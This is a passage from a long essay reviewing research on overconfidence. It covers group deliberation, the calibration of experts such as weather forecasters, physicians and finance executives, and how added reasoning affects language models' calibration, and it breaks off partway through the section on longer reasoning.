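Loss of variety of opinion matters for overconfidence because people tend to treat agreement as a sign of truth. After the discussion, a Boulder liberal with doubts about affirmative action would have found fewer neighbours who shared them than before, although nobody had checked anything. But the study had no politically mixed groups for comparison, and like the mere-thought experiments it measured attitudes, so it can't show that anyone became overconfident.

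*Deliberating About Dollars* (Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, 2000) studied more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 members in total. The juries' awards were systematically higher than the amount their median member had favoured before discussion. The paper attributes this to arguments for high awards being more persuasive than arguments for low ones. When jurors instead rated how severe the punishment should be, discussion raised high ratings and lowered low ones. Discussion also made dollar awards less predictable. There is no correct figure for punitive damages, so accuracy can't be measured directly, but awards should have become more predictable if discussion was making them more accurate.

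### Confidence after talking

Heath and Gonzalez (1995), in *Interaction with others increases decision confidence*, came much closer to testing the hypothesis, because they measured confidence and used questions with right answers. In two of their three studies, people predicted the results of sports events, talked to other people, and then made a final prediction alone. Talking made them more confident but no more accurate. Neither their calibration nor their ability to tell good predictions from bad ones improved.

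The participants also took little notice of disagreement. In the older polarization research on hypothetical dilemmas, people often kept their choice even when all their partners disagreed. If they had been using the conversation to collect information, unanimous opposition should have changed their minds or at least made them less sure.

Heath and Gonzalez conclude that people mostly use such conversations to build a rationale for what they already think. Having to explain a choice makes it feel better founded, whatever the listener says. In their third study, people who worked alone to build a case for their position also became more confident. Heath and Gonzalez call that test preliminary, but its result agrees with Scherer and colleagues' experiments on medical decisions.

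Agreement also raises confidence, and sometimes this is justified. Suppose two people each have a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If they work independently and agree, the probability that they are right is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or 84%. If one adopts the other's answer, the probability stays at 70%.

*Social Corroboration and Opinion Extremity* (1996) describes four studies in which people's opinions became more extreme after others agreed with them. Dental patients, for example, gave more extreme ratings of how comfortable the chair was if another patient or the dentist had agreed with them. In another study, people gave more to charity and felt more confident in their opinions after hearing agreement. Statistical analysis of the last of the four studies suggested that agreement first made people more confident, and that this confidence then made their opinions more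 extreme. Prislin (2012), in *Populism vs. elitism*, cites experiments in which consensus strengthened people's sense that their attitude was correct, which is the part of attitude certainty closest to confidence in an answer.

People seem not to discount agreement that someone has arranged, though they should. In *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009) had people estimate the calories in various foods, then revise their estimates after seeing three other people's. On half the trials, participants were told that the three estimates were drawn at random from a pool of 100. On the rest, they were told that the three were those closest to their own (the instructions are quoted in *Echo Chamber Confidence*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias). The closest estimates are weak evidence about calories, since almost any guess has others close to it in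 a pool that large. Yet people were more confident after seeing them, and their final estimates were less accurate. Because the participants never spoke to one another, the experiment isolates the effect of surrounding oneself with people who agree.

### Pairs that discount outside advice

Confidence gained in a group can also make its members less willing to accept correction. *The Cost of Collaboration* (Minson and Mueller, 2012) compared people working alone with people working in pairs. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Collaboration Can Breed Overconfidence*, 252 people estimated nine quantities about American geography, demographics and commerce, then saw estimates from another person or pair and could revise their own. They started each round with a $30 bonus and lost $1 for every percentage point of error.

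Pairs were more confident than individuals and gave less weight to the advice, about 20% against 32%. A weight of 20% means that someone who first estimates 40 and then hears 60 settles on 44. The pairs' first estimates were slightly better than the individuals', but this advantage disappeared after revision. If the pairs had given the advice as much weight as the individuals did, their final estimates would have been significantly more accurate.

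Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt objected that pairs ought to give advice less weight. A pair's estimate already combines two opinions, so a pair should give one outsider's opinion a third of the weight, while an individual should give it half. By that standard, pairs and individuals were about equally stubborn.

Minson and Mueller (2013) replied that a pair's estimate doesn't contain two independent opinions. The pairs had started talking before either member committed to a number, and their average error was 40.4 percentage points. Averaging the estimates of two people who had never met gave an error of 34.4 points. Pairs would have been most accurate if they had given an individual's advice about 53% of the weight.

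The reply is convincing for these pairs, though it doesn't show that pairs always deserve so little credit. In later replications, pairs were again more confident than individuals and less open to advice, even on some tasks where they were no more accurate. In the pooled data from those experiments, pairs whose members wrote down separate estimates before talking were more accurate than pairs who started talking at once, but they were no more confident and gave advice about the same weight. People apparently expect pairs to do better than individuals and don't notice when one member has merely followed the other.

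### Groups that find the right answer

Discussion helps a lot on some logic problems. In the Wason selection task, people see four cards, for example E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must decide which cards to turn over to test the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". Most people choose the E, or the E and the 4. The right answer is the E and the 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could.

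Moshman and Geil (1998), in *Collaborative Reasoning*, gave this task to 32 students working alone and to 20 groups of five or six. Only 9% of the individuals solved it, compared with 75% of the groups. If groups succeeded only when at least one member would have solved the problem alone, and that member always persuaded the rest, about 38% to 43% of them should have succeeded. The higher figure suggests that some groups worked out an answer none of their members would have reached alone. The comparison is rough because only three individuals solved the task, but the groups did far better, and no one outside the group told them anything.

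In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) tested whether groups do well simply because the most confident member gets her way and happens to be right. They used problems such as this one: A married man is looking at a woman, and she is looking at an unmarried man. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? Most people say they can't tell without knowing whether the woman is married, but the answer is yes. If she is married, she is looking at an unmarried man, and if she isn't, a married man is looking at her.

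Trouche and colleagues had people answer a problem alone, then gave them an argument for a different answer without indicating how confident its author was. Many people switched when the argument supported the right answer, but hardly anyone did when it supported a wrong one. People who had been very sure were as likely to switch as those who had been unsure. In later experiments with adults and ten-year-olds, a group member who had the right answer nearly always convinced the others, even if she wasn't the most confident. Many participants could then solve a new problem of the same kind alone, so they had understood the argument and not just deferred to its author.

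Mercier and Sperber (2011), in *Why Do Humans Reason?*, explain these results by proposing that human reasoning evolved for argument, mainly to persuade other people and to judge their arguments. People are therefore biased and rather lazy when they produce reasons for their own views, but more demanding when they evaluate someone else's. A group that disagrees can divide the work, with each side finding fault with the other's reasons. A person thinking alone, or a group that already agrees, can produce plenty of reasons without anyone testing them.

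This theory accounts for both polarization among like-minded people and success on logic problems. But the experiments don't test its claim about evolution, and people are not always good judges of what others tell them. In four studies by Minson (2011), pairs made numerical estimates, and people gave too little weight to their partner's number, especially when it was far from their own. Working together still made their estimates more accurate, and discussion helped more than simply trading numbers. People gained more by asking their partner how she had reached her estimate than by explaining their own, which fits Heath and Gonzalez's view that explaining oneself mainly builds confidence.

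*The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) likewise reports that people estimated quantities such as the height of the tallest building more accurately after discussing them online. But discussion doesn't help when everyone errs in the same direction. The long-term dance partners in Minson's study shared an inflated view of how well they danced, and estimating their competition scores together made them no more accurate.

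Koriat separated questions that most people initially get right from those that most get wrong. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (2012), Koriat formed "virtual" pairs of people who never met and counted the more confident member's answer as the pair's. This rule beat the better member of the pair on questions that most people get right, but did worse than the worse member on questions that most people get wrong, because people are surer of answers that others share. Koriat (2015) then had pairs talk, on both a perceptual task and general-knowledge questions. Conversation helped them on questions that most people get right and hurt them on questions that most people get wrong, and it did so more strongly than the confidence rule alone.

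### Deliberative polls

In a deliberative poll, organizers survey a random sample of the public before and after the participants study and discuss an issue. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes America in One Room, which brought 523 registered voters to Texas for a long weekend in September 2019. The participants received briefing papers with arguments on both sides, discussed them in politically mixed groups with trained moderators, and questioned panels of experts and politicians. A control group of 844 people answered the same surveys without attending.

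Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on most of the proposals that had divided them most sharply. For instance, Republican support for requiring undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40%, and Democrats became less keen on some expensive social programmes.

The result is nearly the opposite of the one in Colorado but doesn't refute it, because these participants deliberated with feedback. The briefing papers and the experts could show them that they were wrong about a fact. Moderation also isn't the same as accuracy, since a voter who moves towards the centre may be moving away from the better policy.

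### Disagreement, new information and recognizable answers

The groups that did well differed from the groups that only hardened their views in at least three ways. They usually disagreed at the start, some received new information, and some worked on problems whose answer people can recognize once they hear it.

Experiments that varied disagreement directly show that it matters. The depolarization experiments created evenly split groups, and these converged. Yaniv and colleagues found that people became more confident and less accurate when they saw opinions similar to their own rather than random ones. But disagreement isn't always necessary for moderation. In *Does Enclave Deliberation Polarize Opinions?*, Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2015) randomly assigned Finns to discuss immigration in like-minded or mixed groups, with moderators and a written briefing. People opposed to immigration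 became more tolerant even in like-minded groups.

The moderators may have been part of the reason. Strandberg, Himmelroos and Grönlund (2019), in *Do Discussions in Like-Minded Groups Necessarily Lead to More Extreme Opinions?*, compared like-minded groups that talked freely with like-minded groups that had a facilitator and discussion rules. Views became more extreme in the free discussions, and the rules weakened this effect. The evidence on the effect of new information is weaker. America in One Room compared people who attended the weekend with people who stayed at home, so we can't tell how much the briefing papers or the experts contributed. Comparing that weekend with the Colorado meetings doesn't isolate their effect either, because almost everything else differed too.

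Trouche and colleagues partly tested whether people can recognize a right answer. They varied whether an argument supported a right or a wrong answer to the same problem, and people could tell the difference. The larger contrast, between logic puzzles and political issues, can be drawn only by comparing separate studies. *Two heads are better than one*, a thesis, reports that groups that talked did consistently better than pooled individual answers in its first three experiments, but that the benefit was less clear when the task was to detect misinformation. Headlines rarely contain anything that settles whether they are true, and sports fixtures rarely offer anything that settles the result before the game. This may be why Heath and Gonzalez's participants became more confident in their predictions after talking, but no more accurate.

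## Records of experts with and without feedback

A weather forecaster who predicts rain finds out by the next day whether it fell, but a psychotherapist who forms a view of a patient's character may never find out whether it was right. If a lack of feedback causes overconfidence, weather forecasters should be better calibrated than psychotherapists. The records of several professions roughly fit this prediction, but the professions differ in many other ways, and researchers rarely recorded how long the experts had thought.

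### More information with little gain in accuracy

In the classic experiment on clinicians, Stuart Oskamp (1965) had eight clinical psychologists, 18 graduate students and six undergraduates read about a man called Joseph Kidd in four stages. The first stage gave a few basic facts, and the later ones covered his childhood, education and adult life. After each stage, the readers answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about Kidd, each with five options, and said how confident they were. They had to infer the answers from what they had read.

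| Stage | Average confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 26% | 7 points |
| 2 | 39% | 23% | 16 points |
| 3 | 46% | 28% | 18 points |
| 4 | 53% | 28% | 25 points |

Random guessing would give 20% accuracy. From the first stage to the last, accuracy rose by less than half a question out of 25, while confidence rose by about 20 percentage points. According to the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, more than 90% of the readers were overconfident by the end.

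The readers received new evidence at every stage, so this was not quite deliberation without feedback. But nobody told them whether their answers were right, and the evidence barely helped them choose better ones. They also answered the same questions four times, and Norris's colour experiments suggest that repeating a judgement raises confidence by itself. Comparing them with a group that answered four times without reading anything new would have shown how much of the rise in confidence came from the reading.

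The experiment also does not show that years of practice without feedback make clinicians more confident. Earlier studies by Oskamp and by L. R. Goldberg had found that experienced psychologists were less confident in their diagnoses than inexperienced ones.

Later experiments found a similar pattern among people who knew a lot about sport. *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) reports three studies in which extra information raised confidence more than accuracy. In one, also described in The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (2011), experts on college football predicted the results of games. Tsai and colleagues suggest that people don't allow for how poorly they can use the extra information. A thirtieth statistic about a team probably repeats much of what the first ten showed,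 and few people can weigh thirty statistics at once.

In an older experiment, eight horse-racing handicappers predicted 40 races using 5, 10, 20 and then 40 pieces of information that each had picked as most useful. All eight grew steadily more confident, but their average accuracy stayed the same: two improved, three got worse and three didn't change. *The illusion of knowledge* (2007) reports that sports fans who knew the names of the teams they were betting on won less money than fans who didn't, while believing that the names helped them.

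More information doesn't always make people more overconfident. In an experiment published in 1986, people gave ranges that they thought were 90% likely to contain various quantities. The ranges were too narrow, as usual, but less so when people had more information, because they widened their ranges and their predictions improved. The information was evidently useful. Oskamp's readers may have become overconfident because a man's life story feels informative even when it doesn't help answer the questions.

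### Weather forecasters and physicians

The US National Weather Service has routinely given the public a probability of rain since 1965, according to *The Use of Credible Intervals in Temperature Forecasting*. A forecaster who keeps records can count how often it rained after she gave a 30% chance. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded from everyday forecasts and experiments that weather forecasters can give reliable, or well-calibrated, probabilities.

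The forecasters could also give reliable probabilities for temperature, which is more surprising because they had much less practice at it. The Weather Service published temperatures without probabilities. But the forecasters had been comparing their ordinary temperature forecasts with the actual temperatures every day, which may have taught them how large their errors usually were. If so, people can become calibrated without feedback on the probabilities themselves. Forecasters also consult computer-generated forecasts before making their own, so some of their calibration may come from those forecasts.

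Physicians have a worse record. Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (2009), in *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*, reprinted from 1981, studied physicians treating outpatients who might have pneumonia. The physicians overestimated the probability of pneumonia, although they were sensitive to how much different symptoms should count and seemed to account properly for how common the disease was.

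Overestimating the chance of a disease is different from being overconfident, although researchers often cite this study as evidence that experts are overconfident. Suppose a physician puts the chance of pneumonia at 30% when it is really 5%. She favours "no pneumonia" with 70% confidence and would be right 95% of the time, so she is underconfident. If she says 80% when the real figure is 30%, she is overconfident. Physicians may also overestimate the chance of pneumonia because missing a case is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray, but that difference in harm only justifies ordering the X-ray, not giving a higher estimate.

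A later experiment with 118 American internists gives clearer evidence of overconfidence. They diagnosed four written cases, two easier and two harder, as they received the history, physical examination and test results in stages. They got 55.3% of the easier cases right and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence was 7.2 out of 10 on the easier cases and 6.4 on the harder. If 10 means certainty, they were overconfident by about 17 percentage points on the easier cases and 58 on the harder ones.

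The more confident internists asked for fewer additional tests. Overconfidence may therefore sustain itself, since a physician who feels sure doesn't look for the evidence that would correct her. But the experimenters deliberately chose the harder cases to be difficult, so a physician who is well calibrated with her ordinary patients will look badly overconfident on them if she can't tell that they are unusual.

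### Finance chiefs and political experts

*Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) draws on quarterly surveys of senior American finance executives, mostly chief financial officers, from 2001 to 2011. The executives predicted the return on the S&P 500 share index over the next year. They also gave a low figure and a high figure, and thought there was a one in ten chance that the return would fall below the low one and a one in ten chance that it would exceed the high one. The actual return should therefore have landed between the two figures 80% of the time. Across more than 13,300 forecasts, it did so 36.3% of the time, and only 59% of the time even in the calmest quarters.

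An executive with no idea where the stock market was heading could still have given a range of about the right width by looking up past returns. The middle 80% of past annual returns covered 42.2 percentage points, but the executives' ranges averaged only 14.5 points, and just 3.4% of executives gave a range wider than 42.2 points. Executives who gave narrow ranges for the market were also too sure about their own companies' projects, which they presumably knew much more about.

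Usually only 5% to 8% of the executives invited to each survey responded, so the respondents may not have been typical. But Ben-David and colleagues cite a study using 50 years of survey data that found Japanese chief executives similarly miscalibrated.

Political experts often wait years to learn whether a forecast was right, and even then they can argue about whether it was. Philip Tetlock (2005) collected experts' long-term forecasts of political and economic events. According to Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the experts' political forecasts were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers.

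Tetlock also separated "hedgehogs", who explain most events with one big theory, from "foxes", who draw on several. Hedgehogs did worst when they made long-term forecasts within their own field. Their knowledge may have helped them find support for whatever their theory predicted, much as Scherer and colleagues' participants used deliberation to support the treatment they already preferred. This is only one possible explanation, because people choose their own theories and hedgehogs may differ from foxes in other ways. Political forecasters are also not always overconfident. In the scored tournament described in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017), forecasters' confidence roughly matched their accuracy.

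### Two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuitions were often excellent. They expected to disagree when they wrote their paper together, but agreed that people should trust an expert's intuition only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain valid cues, which are signs that reliably go with particular outcomes. The expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

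Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could recognize that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. At first they couldn't explain how they knew. Gary Klein's colleagues interviewed them and identified the signs they were using, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. The infection produces early signs, and an experienced nurse has seen enough sick infants to learn them. A stock trader gets plenty of practice and quick feedback but has no such reliable signs to learn from, because any public information that reliably predicted a share's price would already have changed the price.

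People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein borrow the example of an early twentieth-century physician who often had hunches about which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients. He gave them the disease, and so got quick, clear feedback that seemed to prove him right.

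Feedback can mislead when it covers only some cases. A college admissions officer sees how the students she admitted turn out, but not how the rejected applicants would have done. If 80% of applicants would have succeeded, an officer who picked at random would see about 80% of her choices succeed and might well conclude that she was a good judge of people.

The two conditions mainly explain why some experts are accurate. They don't fully explain overconfidence, because someone with no skill can be perfectly calibrated if she knows she has none. Kahneman and Klein also think confidence often depends on how consistent the available information is, regardless of its quality, so weak but repetitive evidence makes people too sure. Koriat similarly models confidence as following agreement among a person's own thoughts.

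They also note that professionals can be skilled at one part of their job and unskilled at another. A financial analyst may judge well whether a company will succeed commercially but be unable to judge whether its shares are too cheap. Kahneman thinks that such people gain confidence from plentiful feedback on short-term tasks and then become overconfident in their long-term judgements, where feedback is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous".

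### Whether missing feedback is the cause

Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that found real expertise in some occupations, including livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and accountants, and poor performance in others, including stockbrokers, court judges, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts. The first group generally gets better feedback, but Shanteau also found that the things they judge are more predictable and stay the same while they examine them.

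Task difficulty can produce the same pattern as missing feedback. People tend to overestimate their performance on hard questions, even if they reason well, and long-term political forecasting is much harder than forecasting tomorrow's rain. Comparing tasks within one profession doesn't necessarily separate the two effects. Weather forecasters are better at predicting rain and temperature than hail, but hail is harder to predict and also rarer, which gives them fewer chances to learn from it.

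Knowing how often an event happens also helps a forecaster to be well calibrated. In a town where it rains on 5% of days, a forecaster who says 5% every morning is perfectly calibrated without any skill. Weather forecasters can start from local rainfall records, but nobody has comparable records of how often a particular kind of government falls.

Incentives may explain some of the difference between professions. A pundit who sounds certain may be invited back whether or not she was right, while an engineer whose bridge fails faces serious consequences. Kahneman and Klein suggest that the experts Klein studied seemed less prone to overconfidence partly because it put them at direct personal risk. Quick feedback and serious consequences often occur together, since it is easier to blame someone for an error everybody can see.

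Finally, a profession may attract or promote overconfident people. Ben-David and colleagues cite a theory that overconfident managers take large risks and either reach the top or lose their jobs, while more cautious managers stay in the middle. Finance chiefs would then be overconfident because of who gets promoted, however much feedback they received. This explanation works best if overconfidence is a stable trait, and the evidence for that is mixed. Studies that measured how much the same people overestimated themselves on different tests found correlations from 0.07 to about 0.5.

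Feedback can also improve a calibration record without making anyone a better judge. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows that a person who learns each outcome before making her next forecast should always expect to be calibrated. If she doesn't learn the outcomes and regards the events as interchangeable, she should expect to be calibrated only if she also regards the events as independent.

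Linked claims caused the same problem for the logical inductor. Suppose an analyst sensibly puts 20% on each of ten bankruptcies that all depend on one recession. She will look miscalibrated if she makes all the forecasts at once, but not if she learns the first outcome before forecasting the rest.

Weather forecasters normally learn one day's outcome before they forecast the next, so some of their advantage over other professions may come from the timing of their forecasts. But this timing can't explain why other experts are so consistently overconfident, since bad luck with linked events should make people look underconfident about as often as overconfident. Kadane and Lichtenstein suspect that the usual findings of overconfidence are sound.

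### Finance chiefs who learned that they were wrong

Following the same people as they receive feedback removes most of these problems. Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues did this in *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (2020), using a longer run of the same survey of finance chiefs. They could identify the respondent for 14,800 forecasts. In more than 4,000 cases, they had an executive's range, the actual return, and the range the same executive gave a year later.

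The executives' central forecasts were right on average, at about 5% a year, but their ranges contained the actual return only 31.5% of the time. The ranges that missed were 12.3 percentage points wide on average, and the executives who gave them widened their next range by only about 2 points. They did learn from the direction of the miss. When the return fell below their range, they lowered the bottom of the next range more than they raised the top.

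If returns follow a normal distribution with the standard deviation of 17.1 points that Boutros and colleagues report, and the range is centred on the average return, a 12.3-point range should contain the outcome 28% of the time and a 14.3-point range 32% of the time. An executive would need a range of about 43.8 points to reach 80%. The executives' ranges therefore widened after feedback by only about a fifteenth of the increase needed to reach 80%. Some of that widening may not be due to feedback, because people who miss tend to have given unusually narrow ranges, and their next range would probably be somewhat wider anyway.

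The executives also learned less from their misses over time. They widened their ranges by 3 points after a first miss but had stopped widening them by the ninth. Executives who had been most miscalibrated in their first four forecasts widened their ranges by only 3.2% after a miss, compared with 23.7% for the least miscalibrated.

Boutros and colleagues explain this with a model in which executives update their beliefs by the rules of probability but start out far too sure of how much the market varies. Someone with a strong belief should change it only slightly after one surprise, so the model accounts for the slow learning. It doesn't explain why the executives began with such a strong belief when decades of returns were freely available.

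The executives could have discovered the problem by recording how often their ranges were right. Someone whose 80% ranges were right 80% of the time would have only about a 1% chance of being right three times or fewer in eight independent years. At the executives' actual success rate, three in eight would be a typical score or slightly better. Eight years of records should therefore have been enough to make them suspicious, while a weather forecaster collects that many outcomes in just over a week.

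The executives' calibration seems to have worsened over time, since their ranges contained the actual return 36.8% of the time up to early 2011 and 24% afterwards. The number of forecasts makes this comparison look more solid than it is, because everyone in a given survey predicts the same return, and one surprising year can make hundreds of people wrong together. In the first quarter of 2008, all 280 respondents gave ranges that missed the actual return. The whole survey covers only about 16 separate years, so a few unusual ones could account for the change.

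Kahneman had a similar experience in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments hardly predicted who would do well, but he still felt sure about each new candidate. He later called this unjustified confidence the illusion of validity. This is one man's recollection, but like the survey, it suggests that people can receive feedback and barely use it, and statistics about other people's careers are easier to ignore than rain on a day forecast to be dry.

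The finance chiefs received feedback throughout, so even this study doesn't compare a profession before and after feedback began. A hospital network could make that comparison by asking physicians for a probability with each diagnosis, then telling those in randomly chosen clinics what happened to their patients. The physicians and the kinds of patients would stay the same, so neither selection nor difficulty could explain a change. If missing feedback is the cause, overconfidence should fall in those clinics but not in the others. To test deliberation too, the network would have to vary how long physicians thought about each case.

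## Tests of language models given more time to reason

Letting a language model reason before it answers usually improves its calibration. Making it reason for longer adds little, and on questions about obscure facts it often leads models to give wrong answers where they would otherwise have declined to answer. This difference explains much of why reasoning made models less overconfident in some published tests and more overconfident in others. Most of these tests used models from 2024 and 2025, so the numbers may not hold for current ones.

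### Reasoning compared with no reasoning

In 2025, Yoon and colleagues paired six reasoning models with ordinary models from the same four families and tested them on six sets of 1,000 questions. They reported that the reasoning model was better calibrated on every measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons.

Two of the question sets tested general knowledge, where a chain of thought does little for accuracy, so higher accuracy alone can't explain better calibration there. On TriviaQA, the ordinary model Qwen2.5 and a reasoning model built on it, R1-Distill-Qwen, both answered about 72% of questions correctly, but the ECE was 0.129 for Qwen2.5 and 0.042 for R1-Distill-Qwen. Qwen2.5 gave a confidence of 85% or 95% on more than four questions in five, while R1-Distill-Qwen used a wider range of confidence levels. On the harder set, NonambigQA, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 answered fewer questions correctly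 than GLM-4 (57% against 64%) but was still better calibrated.

Two problems make the count of 33 slightly less reliable, but neither changes the overall pattern. The main results give identical figures for two reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, on all six question sets, so one model's figures are probably a copying error. The count also seems to leave out ECE on the four sets that require more reasoning. Including it adds a fourth exception, R1-Distill-Qwen on mathematics.

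How the researchers asked for confidence matters more. In the main experiment, models chose among ten labelled ranges. When Yoon and colleagues asked for a bare number instead, the reasoning model had the higher ECE on NonambigQA in three of four pairs. The difference was tiny in two of those three but large for GLM (0.306 against 0.217). The reasoning models' confidence still separated right from wrong answers better in all four pairs. The improvement in discrimination therefore seems more robust than the improvement in calibration.

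Reasoning models also remained overconfident. R1-Distill-Qwen answered only 49% of the NonambigQA questions correctly but rarely gave a confidence below 55%.

Zhao and colleagues found mostly similar benefits when they turned on reasoning in models that can run with or without it. On SimpleQA, a set of short questions about obscure facts, GPT-5 answered 20% correctly and 25% wrongly with almost no reasoning, and declined the rest. With a low level of reasoning, it answered 41% correctly and 15% wrongly. The small model Qwen3-8B answered almost none of the questions correctly in either mode. Reasoning can't supply missing facts, as the data-processing inequality implies, but it cut the model's wrong answers from 77% to 30% by making it answer "I don't know" far more often.

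Gemini 2.5 Flash was one exception. With reasoning on, it gave more right answers on SimpleQA (22% against 13%) but also many more wrong ones (48% against 29%). With reasoning off, it declined to answer most of the questions.

### Finding every solution

Some problems have several right answers, and a model can be overconfident about having found them all. For example, five different subsets of the numbers 8, 14, 16, 18, 22, 25, 38, 40, 45 and 48 add up to 62. If a model lists two of them and reports 95% confidence that its list is complete, it is overconfident by 55 percentage points, because it has found only 40% of the solutions.

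Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, tested models on problems of this kind and on finding every timetable that satisfies a list of constraints. They paired three models that reasoned briefly with three that reasoned at length. On the timetables, every model that reasoned briefly had a calibration error above 78 points, calculated using the share of solutions found instead of accuracy. The long-reasoning model in each pair had a lower error, which was below 10 points for OpenAI's o4-mini but still above 56 for Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1, the two with openly available weights.

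Two of the three pairs consist of different models (DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-4o mini with o4-mini), so differences in training may explain as much of the improvement as the length of the reasoning does. The third pair is a single model, Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning switched on and off.

The wording of the confidence question is another weakness. Guan and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence "in the proposed answer". A model could reasonably take this to mean confidence that the solutions it listed were valid, not that the list was also complete. Counting an incomplete list as a failure is still fair, because the models had been told to find every solution, but some of the enormous overconfidence may come from this ambiguity. Long reasoning may have helped partly by making the lists more complete, so that it mattered less how a model read the question.

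### Confidence as the reasoning unfolds

To separate the effect of reasoning from other differences between models, Yoon and colleagues cut each chain of thought at eleven points, from beginning to end, and had the model give an answer and a confidence at each one. Accuracy on the general-knowledge questions hardly changed as the reasoning went on, but the reasoning models' calibration improved steadily. The ordinary models' calibration did not improve steadily, and on NonambigQA it was slightly worse at the end of their much shorter reasoning than before they began.

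This is close to a direct test of the hypothesis, and for reasoning models the result goes against it. On NonambigQA, R1-Distill-Qwen was right 46% of the time with no reasoning and 49% with its full reasoning, while its ECE fell from 0.359 to 0.195. If all of that error was overconfidence, which is likely for a model that so rarely gives low ratings, reasoning without feedback lowered its average confidence from about 82% to 69%. The comparison may exaggerate the improvement, because answering at once is unfamiliar to a model trained to reason first. But the ordinary Qwen2.5, which was not trained that way, had an ECE of 0.297, which is also worse than R1-Distill-Qwen's with full reasoning.

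Yoon and colleagues then had another model, GPT-4.1, edit R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning before R1-Distill-Qwen gave its answer and confidence. One edit removed hedges such as "I think" and "maybe". Another removed any backtracking and the alternatives R1-Distill-Qwen had considered, leaving only what supported its final answer.

| Reasoning available to the model | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, NonambigQA |
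|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.042 | 0.195 |
| Hedges removed | 0.109 | 0.262 |
| Alternatives and backtracking removed | 0.161 | 0.341 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.359 |

Removing the alternative answers from the chain of thought made calibration about as bad as having no chain at all, although accuracy stayed within a point of the original. This edit also shortened the text, which may explain part of the difference. But removing the model's explicit assessment of its confidence had much less effect, which suggests that considering other answers helps calibration more than assessing confidence directly. The hedges also mattered, so the model's confidence seems to depend partly on how its reasoning was worded.

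Ordinary models became better calibrated when they copied this style. Yoon and colleagues showed them three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen exploring and expressing doubt before it answered. On NonambigQA, GLM-4's expected calibration error fell from 0.338 to 0.126, though Qwen2.5's fell only from 0.309 to 0.269. The models had not been retrained, so at least part of the benefit must come from what they write.

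Guan and colleagues found the same direction of change when they interrupted models' long reasoning at intervals. With more rounds of reflection, the models found more of the solutions and became less confident. Guan and colleagues also report that longer chains of reasoning were associated with lower confidence, but this is weaker evidence because harder problems tend to produce longer chains.

### A small test that seems to show the opposite

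*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) argues that extended reasoning can induce overconfidence. It used 47 trick questions, such as how many days a frog needs to climb a 10-metre wall if it climbs 3 metres each day and slides back 2 each night. The answer is 8, because the frog reaches the top on the eighth day, before it can slide back. Only one model, the small Llama-3.1-8B, answered at more than one reasoning budget, set by prompts that asked for no reasoning, two or three sentences, a step-by-step solution, or several approaches with checks.

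Adding the reported accuracy to the reported overconfidence gives the average confidence at each level.

| Reasoning | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 95.4% | 49.3 points | 0.044 |
| Light | 73.2% | 98.1% | 24.9 points | 0.104 |
| Medium | 65.3% | 98.9% | 33.6 points | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 73.9% | 98.4% | 24.5 points | 0.015 |

The model's overconfidence halved between no reasoning and heavy reasoning. Accuracy rose by 28 points, while confidence started at 95% and could rise only slightly. The only sign of the predicted drift is that the model did worse with medium reasoning than with light reasoning, which could easily be chance with 47 questions.

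The reported ECE can't be right, because ECE ignores the sign of the gaps and so can never be smaller than the overall gap. An overconfidence of 49.3 points requires an ECE of at least 0.493, more than ten times the figure given. Taken at face value, the reported ECE also falls from light to heavy reasoning, the opposite of what the theory predicts for long chains.

Only 574 of the 1,368 responses from the study's two models were usable. The rest included refusals and hedged replies without a number. If models hedge more when they are unsure, leaving those replies out makes the remainder look too confident.

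### Making models reason for longer

The evidence is less favourable when experimenters make a reasoning model reason for longer. Zhao and colleagues tested 14 reasoning models between June 2025 and March 2026 on three sets of factual questions, without search or other tools. They told most of the models to say "I don't know" unless they were sure of the answer. To lengthen the reasoning, they raised the effort setting or token budget, or added the word "Wait" each time a model was about to stop.

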